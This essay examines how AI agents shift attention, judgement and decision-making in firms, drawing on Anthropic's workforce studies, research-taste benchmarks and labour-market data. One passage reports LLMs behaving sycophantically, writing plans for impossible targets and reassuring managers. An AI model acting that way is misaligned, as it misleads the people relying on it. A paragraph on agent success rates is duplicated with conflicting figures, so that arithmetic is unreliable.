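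Their main example is powered flight. At the start of the twentieth century, most of the evidence, including the failures and deaths of earlier experimenters, suggested that people would not fly soon. A system that weighed the published evidence would have advised the Wright brothers to give up. The brothers believed that people could fly soon, so they split the task into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to test wings.

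This story fits Simon's own theory, because splitting flight into three parts turns an ill-structured problem into better-structured ones, and a theory about wings directs the search for a good wing. Simon also tried to show that programs could discover scientific laws. *Scientific Discovery* (1987), which he wrote with Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow, describes one called BACON. Two of its rules were enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun (D) to the time it takes to go round (P). One rule calculates the ratio of two quantities if they rise together, and the other calculates their product if one rises while the other falls.

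| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program computes their ratio, D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

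Felin and Holweg can fairly reply that people gave BACON its two columns of data, distance and time, whereas Kepler had to decide that these were worth comparing. The 2026 proofs are harder for them to explain, because finding a new argument takes more than prediction from old ones. But people chose those questions too, one of them 167 years ago.

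## Whether human attention and judgement remain scarce

People who choose questions for AI agents also have to deal with the answers. The most detailed measurements of the time this takes come from Anthropic's study of its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 16 October 2026) concludes that human attention has become "the bottleneck for agent output" there. Firms will keep Simon's reason for dividing decisions among many people only if attention remains the bottleneck as AI improves.

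### How Anthropic studied itself

Wilmers and colleagues interviewed 17 employees and used employment records, logs of AI use, counts of output in several jobs, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars and interviewers' scorecards on job candidates. A Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* ("Changes in employment at Anthropic"), explains how they defined each measure.

By August 2026, agents were running for six hours for every hour that employees worked, and for 19 hours in the research departments. The count covers only sessions that an employee directed. It adds together the hours of all the agents in a session and assumes that employees work forty hours a week, so six to one means 240 agent-hours a week for each employee. Since a week has only 168 hours, the average employee must often have had more than one agent running at once.

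The ratio measures activity, so an hour an agent spends on a wrong approach counts as much as an hour that solves the problem. The count also excludes only waits longer than thirty minutes. If it includes shorter waits, the agents worked less than the ratio suggests.

Commits (saved code changes) per engineer at Anthropic had risen about fivefold since December 2025. But the company had tripled in size in a year, so output might have changed for other reasons. Wilmers and colleagues therefore compared 192 engineers who took up agents with 74 who did not. If one engineer went from 20 commits a month to 50 after taking up agents, while another without agents went from 20 to 25, they would attribute 25 of the first engineer's 30 extra commits to the agents. They found that engineers produced significantly more code once they took up agents.

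As Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge, the engineers chose when to start using agents, and someone who started at the beginning of a big project would have written more code anyway. To check quality, the researchers compared code from agents with code that the same employee wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. The company deleted or reversed both kinds about equally often. This is reassuring if people were checking the code, but the comparison misses any faults that nobody noticed.

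### Agents that wait for people

*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. In a 100-minute session, the agent would work for 20 minutes and wait for 80. Doubling the agent's speed would shorten the session only to 90 minutes, whereas a person who replied twice as fast would shorten it to 60.

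People therefore limit how much the agents produce, but more output wouldn't necessarily be worth having. An idle agent costs little, so employees have good reason to open more sessions than they can attend to. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

Agents also use up engineers' attention by making minor requests sound as urgent as serious ones. One engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed about opening a juice box as about a bleeding finger. Hochstein thinks agents can't tell when an interruption is worthwhile because they lack a good model of what the engineer is doing. Developers may be able to fix this, so it is weak evidence that human attention will always be scarce.

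### Simon's test applied to the reading

Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week. They assumed 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, the unit of text that an LLM processes. At that rate, twelve hours of reading covers 180,000 words, or 240,000 tokens.

Simon's 1971 rule was that a system saves attention only if it absorbs more information than it produces. The last column of the table applies this rule by assuming that agents spare each employee twenty hours a week of other reading. It shows how much of the output an employee could read before using up those hours. The twenty-hour figure is invented, but the reading times are the study's, as Hochstein reports them.

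| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Words | Share that fits into 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 180,000 | All, with 8 hours to spare |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 390,000 | 77% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 645,000 | 47% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 6.4 million | 5% |

In engineering and research, agents can pass the test only if nearly all their output goes unread. Much of it can safely go unread, such as abandoned drafts and code that automated tests can check. For the rest, engineers depend on whatever an agent or a dashboard picks out, much as the claims manager depended on the analyst's 5%. The estimate may also be too low for code that somebody needs to review, because checking code for mistakes takes longer than reading prose.

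The study's main measures don't include the reading that agents save people, so the test has no definite result for Anthropic. If agents saved people five hours of reading, even the marketing staff would lose seven hours a week by reading everything. Under the rule, time that people take from one another also counts. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, and technical staff who manage nobody spend 16% more. For an engineer who used to have ten hours of meetings a week, that is another 1.6 hours. The company's growth explains part of the increase.

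### Managing agents and hiring for judgement

Employees also devote a larger share of their sessions to "meta-work", the study's term for tasks such as writing instructions for agents, building dashboards to monitor them and arranging for one agent to review another. That share rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* ("Anthropic releases internal employment report"). An automatic classifier produced the figures from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. Some press accounts wrongly treat them as shares of working time rather than of sessions.

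Until spring 2026, one team wrote short pieces of text for Claude's website, including the greetings users see. It then began using AI to write them and moved on to writing prompts for Claude and tests of its output. In Simon's terms, the team went from producing options to setting the aspiration level. Hochstein connects such changes with cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety research whose central idea is that automation changes people's work instead of simply reducing it.

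The junior share of the company's technical hires also fell, from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the junior share of its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that these are shares of a growing total. Technical staff went from 61% of the workforce to 56% while the company tripled in size. The number of junior technical staff therefore probably rose. If all these changes covered the same period, a company that began with 100 employees would have gone from about 13 junior technical staff to about 24.

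In an April 2026 survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers reported hiring less because of AI. Interviewers for technical jobs now write more about candidates' autonomy and judgement and less about specialist knowledge. Hochstein infers that Anthropic trusts agents with the well-defined tasks that juniors used to do, but not yet with a senior engineer's decisions. These managers know the agents well, so their opinion deserves some weight, but they would hire the same way if they expected agents to acquire judgement in two years.

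Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells the agents whose effects it measured. When the study came out, the company expected to go public, possibly within weeks. Outside researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report and its framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), and Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Nobody outside the company can reproduce the results, because it published totals and charts without the underlying data. One employee spoke of "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything, so the agent hours partly reflect company policy.

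The interest affects some findings more than others. High output per employee is good advertising, and so is the bottleneck, since it implies the agents are too fast for the staff. The company gains less by admitting that none of its measures to protect employees "directly address the slowdown in junior hires". The company is also an extreme case. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies, covers a wider range of firms.

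### Agents that relieve the bottleneck

Some employees have responded to the many requests from their agents by building another agent to sort them. Suppose an engineer receives 100 requests a week, five of them urgent, and spends three minutes on each, or five hours in all. A sorting agent passes on 20 requests, including four of the urgent ones, and handles the other 80 itself. The engineer saves four hours a week but misses one urgent request. The arrangement is worthwhile if the time saved is worth more than the harm from missing that request.

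The engineer can find the agent's misses only by checking what it held back. Checking ten of the 80 each week takes half an hour and gives a one-in-eight chance of finding the urgent one. The agent therefore replaces most of the attention that sorting requires, but somebody still has to decide how many misses to accept and how long to spend looking for them.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October without any help, compared with 23% in March. Suppose that ten tasks would take a person three hours each, that checking each agent's attempt takes half an hour, and that a person has to redo every failure from scratch. The agents would save about two of the thirty hours at the March rate and almost nine at the October rate. Doubling the success rate more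 than quadruples the saving because checking takes five hours in either case.

Where a person still checks the work, the time saved depends heavily on how often agents succeed. Suppose ten tasks would take a person three hours each, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a person has to redo every failure from scratch. If the agents succeed at three of the tasks, they save four of the thirty hours. If they succeed at six, they save thirteen. Doubling the success rate more than triples the time saved, because checking takes five hours in either case.

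*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose the next experiment on eight open-ended problems in AI research, a task that might seem to need more judgement than sorting requests or reviewing code. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted their results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carried them out. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a widely used AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard.

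The score measures how little computing a researcher needs to match the experts' result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it would need about nine chip-hours where the best expert needed twenty. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, or from about 17 chip-hours down to fewer than five. A run by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

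The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has kept improving at the slower pace. Recent models have therefore improved more at reaching a good result quickly than at reaching a better one. Sherburn also gave the models the problem, so the test doesn't show whether they would have chosen one worth solving.

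### Where models still judge badly

Models have done badly at choosing between research proposals. In *TASTE*, a different test from TasteVal, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better, keeping 92 pairs on which experienced researchers largely agreed. Human researchers choose the preferred proposal an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 chose it 60% of the time, and guessing would score 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so the model may have done little better than guessing. The test also treats human opinion as the truth, so a model that judged proposals better than people do would lose marks when it disagreed with them.

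In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. This fits the results of TasteVal and TASTE, though neither pair of tasks is a clean comparison. Researchers can see within days whether an experiment worked, but may need years to agree that a question was worth asking, so developers have much less data for training a model to choose questions.

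### Telling a lasting limit from a temporary one

Agents are taking over two parts of what people usually call judgement: choosing the next step towards a given goal and checking work against a given standard. TasteVal suggests that agents are rapidly getting better at choosing the next step. The evidence on checking is thinner, because Anthropic's staff use agents to review work but the study doesn't measure how many mistakes the agents catch. In about 400,000 sessions with Claude's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. The sessions record how people chose to divide the work, which may not reflect how well Claude could have planned it.

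No test described here shows that AI can take over setting the goals or taking responsibility for the results. An agent can propose a goal, but nobody has an agreed way to score one, as Farrell and Shalizi argued about conflicting aims in government.

Responsibility for results is partly a matter of law and custom, since nobody can punish an AI agent as they would an employee. But a person can be responsible for work without paying attention to it. An engineer may be responsible for 6.4 million words a week and read a twentieth of them. Responsibility keeps attention scarce only where a court, a regulator or an employer requires the responsible person to understand the work.

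The share of time that agents spend waiting for people can't show whether the need for human attention is shrinking, because it also depends on how long the agents work. Suppose a better model cuts an agent's work in a session from 20 minutes to 10 and its wait for a person from 80 minutes to 60. The wait is 20 minutes shorter, yet its share of the session rises from 80% to 86%.

A better measure would be how many minutes of human time a finished piece of work requires as one AI model replaces another, with the mix of tasks and the error rate held constant. Farach's model assumes that a manager's time per worker cannot fall below a minimum. The table applies this idea to a task that initially takes an hour of human attention, with each new AI model halving the part of that hour that AI can remove.

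| Human minutes per task | At first | After 1 new model | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 60 | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Floor of 10 minutes | 60 | 35 | 22.5 | 16.3 | 13.1 |

After one new model, the two paths are only five minutes apart, a difference that a slightly easier batch of tasks could hide. After four new models, the figure on one path is more than three times the figure on the other. A study of one company over a year and a half is probably too short to tell the two paths apart. The error rate also matters, because a firm could cut review time to zero by approving everything unread.

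Even a steady minimum of employee time might reflect habit or regulation. To find out whether the remaining minutes improve anything, an insurer could record the agent's decision on each spoilage claim before an employee sees the file. It could then follow the agent's decision on a random half of the claims and the employee's on the rest, and thoroughly investigate a sample from each half. If mistakes were equally common in both, the employee's attention was not improving accuracy. The same trial would not work for the fraud limit, because the insurer cannot count mistakes in a limit until somebody has decided how much a customer's wait is worth.

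## Where decisions move inside firms that adopt AI

A trial on spoilage claims would show whether employees get better at one kind of decision, but not who makes decisions across the firm. Decisions can move down to less experienced staff, up to managers, across to another specialism, or into software. Economists have looked for these shifts in experiments on individual workers, and interviewers have asked about them at firms that already use AI.

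*Working with AI*, which Anthropic published on 23 November 2026, draws on 66 interviews that Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory held at 58 American companies, all Anthropic customers. The companies included law firms, hedge funds, trucking companies and century-old manufacturers. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the companies for variety and not as a representative sample, so the interviews can show that a change happens but not how common it is. They also leave out firms that tried Claude and gave it up.

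### Down to less experienced staff

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). It studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a software company that introduced an AI assistant to different teams at different times. The assistant suggested replies during each conversation, which workers could use, edit or ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled gained about a third, while the best workers became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. The assistant used an LLM from the GPT-3 family, so the study is already dated as a test of AI.

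The developers had trained the assistant to favour replies like those the best workers gave. In Simon's terms, newcomers received decision premises from their most skilled colleagues without asking. They handled more cases alone, but they may not have exercised more judgement, since other people's habits had shaped the replies they were shown.

Customers also asked to speak to a manager about a quarter less often. In Garicano's model, if workers refer a quarter fewer questions to their supervisor, a supervisor of 12 people can oversee 16. The direction of the change supports the model's prediction that workers settle more problems themselves when knowledge is easier to acquire. But the researchers measured conversations, not the number of supervisors, and a supervisor who also coaches staff and arranges shifts can't take on four more people just because fewer customers ask for a manager.

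One law firm in the Anthropic interviews has deliberately moved judgement down to its junior lawyers. AI now writes the first draft of some legal documents, which used to be a junior lawyer's job, so the firm has junior and senior lawyers review and correct the drafts together (虎嗅网, *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* ["Anthropic exposes a surreal record of AI shaking up the workplace: send it to your efficiency-obsessed boss"], 2026). Juniors get practice at judging work much earlier than they used to, but this takes up senior lawyers' time, which is the firm's scarcest resource in the hierarchy models.

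In another interview, a legal assistant recalled that two partners had called him in to discuss his use of AI. He expected to lose his job, but they had noticed that his letters were better than his colleagues' and wanted to know how he wrote his prompts. He prefers to keep his methods to himself. In the hierarchy models, people who know the answer supply it to anyone who pays for their time, but this assistant has a reason not to, because his knowledge is worth more to him while nobody else at the firm has it.

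### Sideways into other specialisms

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) tested whether AI can stand in for a colleague from another department. In a one-day workshop, 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble developed product ideas. Each person was randomly assigned to work alone or in a pair, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4, now an old model. Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side. The last column of the table converts the quality gains into ranks, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

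| Who developed the idea | Gain in quality (standard deviations) | Rank of a typical idea among 100 from people alone without AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | – | 50th from the bottom |
| A pair | 0.24 | 59th |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 64th |
| A pair with AI | 0.39 | 65th |

In one study, one person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it. Researchers working without AI tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI both groups proposed a balanced mixture. In an experiment reported a year earlier in *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024), 435 people worked in 122 teams that had no AI, one connection to ChatGPT or one for every member. AI improved the teams' work, but teams with a connection for every member gained no more than those with one.

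The Procter & Gamble workshop tested only part of what a colleague contributes, because nobody had to manufacture the ideas. The experiment therefore could not show whether a commercial manager working alone with AI would miss a fault that a chemist would have found months later. It is good evidence that AI supplies some premises from other fields, but it gives little reason to think a firm can do without the people who used to supply them.

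Coding agents can move decisions further, because people who can't program can now direct software that writes programs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers sessions by about 235,000 people. An automatic classifier inferred each user's occupation from the transcript and rated how well they understood the task. An accountant who has never written code counts as an expert if they can specify exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must enforce and notice when it mishandles the end of the month. A session counted as a verified success if the classifier rated the user's goal as met and the transcript contained hard evidence of this, such as a passed test.

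Software professionals reached verified success in 34% of sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Understanding the task mattered more than occupation. Across all kinds of session, novices succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least an intermediate grasp of the task. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without any code, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else.

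These results count against one hypothesis in MIT IPC's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), a report on more than twenty companies. The hypothesis is that expertise with AI matters more than expertise in the subject. The results are not conclusive, because the classifier rated both the user's expertise and the session's outcome from the same transcript, and a smooth session can make the user look knowledgeable. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone went on to use the code.

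The call-centre and coding results resemble the pattern in Ide and Talamàs's model. Novices gained most from an assistant that only gave advice, and did worst with an agent that carried out the work. The results for experts fit the model less well, because in the model the most knowledgeable people gain most from autonomous AI, whereas in the coding sessions experts did only slightly better than intermediates. Part of the experts' advantage may lie in attempting harder tasks, which Anthropic's analysis would hide because it compared each session with others of similar value.

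Some of the interviewed firms have rewritten jobs around this possibility. One merged product managers, designers, developers and testers into a single role. Another made one person responsible for each customer from first contact to after-sales service. A former airport operations manager built software to track vehicles. Quality-control staff at a chemical plant wrote a program to monitor filtration, and learned from Claude that the language they were using was Python.

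People who take on work outside their own role often leave work for somebody else. The operations director of a large law firm decided against building a recruitment dashboard with AI because a commercial product cost $30 to $100 a month, and a home-made one would have needed a recruiter to act as its software engineer.

### Up to managers and executives

One company in the study decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could use AI to query its databases themselves. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, objects that juniors learn what to question in a result by writing and defending such queries.

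Some of the decision has moved to the AI, which has taken over the uncertainty absorption that used to give analysts their influence. Suppose an insurance director asks how many customers left after a delayed claim. If 40 cancelled all their policies and 60 cancelled one of two, the answer is 40 or 100, depending on what "left" means. An analyst used to choose the definition, and might have asked the director about it. Now the AI chooses unless the director specifies one, and a director who has never written a query may not realise that there was a choice.

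AI also lets managers see more of what their staff do. 虎嗅网 describes supervisors who begin the day with an AI-generated report on each employee's workload and error rate, and who can immediately ask why someone slowed down in a particular hour. An engineering executive said that people now have to make their work intelligible to the boss's AI agent as well as to the boss. Both examples fit what Bloom and colleagues found, that workers tend to have less autonomy where communication is cheaper, but two anecdotes can't show that AI usually has this effect.

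Deloitte, a consultancy that advises companies on such changes, predicts that the middle "relay" layers of management, whose staff gather, summarise and pass on information, will shrink and that each remaining supervisor will oversee more people, as the hierarchy models imply. Anthropic's interviews include a small example of relay work being automated at a construction company, where project managers used to telephone every site each morning and write up the progress for clients. An AI agent now does this, and the managers are still employed but use the time to discuss more important matters with clients.

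Even a clear fall in the number of managers could have causes other than AI. In September 2024 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told the company's divisions to raise the ratio of other staff to managers by at least 15%. He gave bureaucracy, not AI, as the reason. To show that AI makes firms flatter, researchers would have to track the number of management layers for several years in firms that adopted it and in similar firms that did not.

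### Into the system

In the coding sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Planning included deciding what counted as finished, which Simon would call setting the aspiration level. Claude made the other 30% or so of the planning decisions, a kind that people usually regard as their own. Some users will have handed these over on purpose, while others may not have noticed they had a choice.

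An experiment on radiologists shows how hard it can be to share a decision with software. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports how 180 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The system was an image classifier from before the spread of LLMs, so its accuracy is of historical interest only. It was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their assessments on average. The radiologists gave too little weight to the predictions and too much to their own reading. They also treated the two as independent, although both were based on the same image.

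The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, can be expensive. Suppose that half the claims an insurance handler receives are fraudulent, and that old-looking photographs are three times as common in fraudulent claims as in genuine ones. A handler who sees such a photograph should put the chance of fraud at 75%. An AI system given the same photograph also produces an estimate of 75%. If the handler treats this as fresh evidence, the odds of fraud go from three to one to nine to one, and the chance of fraud appears to be 90%. An insurer that refuses claims when the estimated chance of fraud is above 80% would then refuse this one, even though the evidence supports an estimate of only 75%.

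Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless people learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either the radiologist or the AI rather than both. Allianz's German pet insurance business divides its claims similarly. The radiology finding also complicates Jemielniak's warning about automation bias, because the radiologists erred partly by deferring too little to the AI.

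Advice can change a decision even when a manager gives it only partial weight. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) cites research in which algorithmic advice carried 25% to 30% of the weight in managers' final decisions. If a claims manager believes the fraud rate is 5% and an AI system reports 9%, a weight of 30% raises the manager's estimate to 6.2%. In a department where staff check every claim by hand once the estimate exceeds 6%, that increase is enough to start the checks.

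In their own experiment, Ozturk Birim and colleagues studied premises that pass in the opposite direction, from the manager to the AI. They gave four LLMs, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 30 business scenarios containing deliberate ambiguities. One was an order to review "all new and under-performing channels", which could mean only the channels that are both new and under-performing, or every channel that is either. The models' advice improved when a person first answered clarifying questions, especially in how well it respected the constraints of the task. Some models challenged flawed instructions and others complied. An LLM is sycophantic if it agrees with a user's mistaken view. Asked to plan for a sales target that is arithmetically impossible, a sycophantic model writes the plan and gives the manager reasons to believe the target is sound.

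The experiment tested what the models wrote, not what managers did with it. It still shows a danger for firms that treat AI as an independent check, because a director who states a preferred answer in the prompt may get agreement and mistake it for confirmation. At one of the interviewed companies, the chief investment officer discovered that AI-generated financial forecasts were based on outdated assumptions. Anyone who had already used the forecasts had accepted those assumptions as premises without seeing them.

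Employees may resist when a firm tries to put their judgement into software. One company built an agent to check documents against its approval rules, hoping to double its reviewers' output and cut the next year's planned reviewer hiring by more than 90%. Neely reports that the company had made the hiring cut, whereas 虎嗅网 describes it as a target that ran into difficulty. Doubling output can cut hiring this much when the workload is growing. A firm with 100 reviewers that would otherwise need 210 to keep up has to hire 110. If its reviewers work twice as fast, it needs 105 and hires five. If they work only 50% faster, it needs 140, and hiring falls by 64%.

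The actual speed depended on the reviewers, who saw no reason to do twice as much. Some finished a document in two minutes, while others still took more than ten, and the managers considered offering gift cards to speed them up. The fast reviewers may have been better at using the tool, or they may have been approving whatever it recommended. A firm can't tell which from review times alone, so rewarding speed could encourage reviewers to stop checking the tool's recommendations.

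A firm also needs its experts' help to write the instructions and judge the results. One employee compared cooperating with such a project to building one's own coffin. Simon assumed that loyal employees would share what they knew with the organisation, but they have less reason to do so when it may not need them afterwards.

### Giving people a tool and rebuilding the work

When individuals get an AI tool, they change the parts of their work that they control. Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, followed 187,489 open-source software developers between 2022 and 2024. GitHub had given its coding assistant free to the people who ran the most popular projects on its platform, so the researchers could compare those who just qualified with those who just missed. Access raised coding's share of the developers' activity by about 12% and reduced project management's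 share by about 25%. A developer who had spent 40 hours a month on coding and 20 on managing a project would spend about 45 and 15 with the assistant.

Open-source developers largely choose their own tasks, which most employees can't do. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) describes a six-month trial with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. In the second half of the trial, those who used the tool spent two fewer hours on email each week. The researchers found no change in the time people spent in meetings or in their mix of tasks.

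This result is weak evidence against the reorganisation claim. People can answer their email faster without consulting anyone, but they can't abolish a meeting that their colleagues still attend. An experiment that gives a tool to scattered individuals holds the organisation nearly constant by design. It measures AI's effect within the old arrangement of work, and would produce much the same result whether or not a new arrangement would be better. The same limit applies to the trials in the call centre and at Procter & Gamble.

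Firms can change the arrangement, and *Working with AI* is most informative about those that did. The interviewees described nearly 300 uses of AI. Where they said whether a use had brought benefits, 55% had raised output or quality, 19% had cut costs and 7% had directly helped staff, nearly always by removing tedious work. Only 1% had given people more time off. The remaining 19% had produced no business value so far, and in about a quarter of those, checking had used up the time saved, according to AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026) ("AI paid off where firms rebuilt the organisation"). The figure for staff may be too low. One executive complained that employees were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them so that they could walk their dogs.

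The most valuable uses of AI tended to require the most organisational change, such as new roles, new approval procedures or a rebuilt department. Tools that fitted into the existing routine, such as help with presentations, usually brought little benefit. An operations director in hospitality explained that an individual has no authority to change how the work is done.

Several failures support this explanation. One law firm's central office built automations that the intended users hardly touched. 自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026) ("AI systems get built but don't catch on") reports that some firms shelved automation that worked, or went back to doing the job by hand, because staff objected or nobody had rearranged the surrounding work. An equipment manufacturer found that AI could easily translate its product's screens into ten languages, but dropped the idea because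 it had no support staff who spoke them.

The obstacles interviewees mentioned were also mostly organisational. They mentioned having too much AI output to review 49 times, resistance from staff 43 times, and the need for expert checking and testing 42 times, but sceptical customers 13 times and regulation four times. AI Founders infers that a better model would make the queue for review longer because it would produce more output. That holds only if people keep checking the same proportion of the output, and they have a reason to check less if the model makes fewer mistakes.

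The link between reorganisation and value is harder to interpret than the failures are. Managers are more likely to rebuild a department around a use of AI that already looks promising, so the value may have caused the reorganisation. A manager who has spent a year merging four jobs into one also has a motive to say it was worthwhile, and the interviews did not measure value independently. A firm could test whether reorganisation itself adds value by giving the same software to forty claims teams and rebuilding the queue in twenty of them, chosen at random. If all forty teams had the same output, staffing and pay a year later, that would be evidence against even the weak form of the reorganisation claim.

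## Whether jobs and pay follow tasks or organisation

Economists can't run an experiment that reorganises a random half of an economy's firms, so they look for AI's effects on jobs in payrolls, job advertisements and government surveys. Forecasts made without such evidence have a poor record. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review reports that radiologists are now in short supply, although American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products. One possible reason is that an ageing population needs more scans. Another is that the tasks in a radiologist's job are hard to separate. Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in *Messy Jobs* (2026) that this is true of most jobs.

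The two positions make different predictions about jobs in general:

| | Task replacement | Reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| Where jobs disappear | In occupations with many tasks that AI does more cheaply | In firms that divide the work differently, so one occupation can fare well in some firms and badly in others |
| Who loses | Whoever used to do those tasks | Juniors, managers or specialists, depending on who takes over their decisions |
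| Total employment | Falls unless cheaper output or new tasks create enough work | May hold steady while seniority and job content change |
| Timing | Once AI costs less than the worker | After firms have changed roles and procedures |

### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, the share of tasks that an LLM could speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others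 (89 rather than 110 for every 100 employed at the start).

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The shortfall comes from reduced hiring, since young people in exposed jobs have not become more likely to leave or lose them.

Base pay has hardly diverged between occupations exposed to AI and other occupations. That could mean AI has raised the value of some workers and lowered that of others, or that employers are slow to change salaries. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some exposed occupations.

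The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of only 2 percentage points between the most and least exposed groups in a national survey for 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

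Government records point in the same direction. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compared industries within states. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

### Firms that adopted AI and firms that did not

An occupation can shrink for reasons unrelated to AI, so some economists compare firms instead. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, combined online résumés of about 65 million American workers with job advertisements from more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so.

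In the May 2026 version of the paper, junior employment at adopting firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms in the six quarters from the start of 2023. Senior employment kept to its earlier trend. Junior employment had followed similar trends in both groups of firms since 2015, which makes it less likely that adopters were already cutting back. Slower hiring again explains most of the fall.

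These adopters are under 4% of the firms but have about 16% of the jobs. If they also have 16% of the junior jobs, a 9% fall in their junior jobs removes only 1.4% of all junior jobs, far too few to produce the gap in the ADP records. Other firms must be hiring fewer juniors too, perhaps because their employees use AI without an integrator, or because something else is reducing hiring.

In Denmark, adoption had no such effect. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and teaching. Workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT existed. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared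 each group with its own past, they found no change in earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Even workers who saved more than an hour a day saw no difference in pay.

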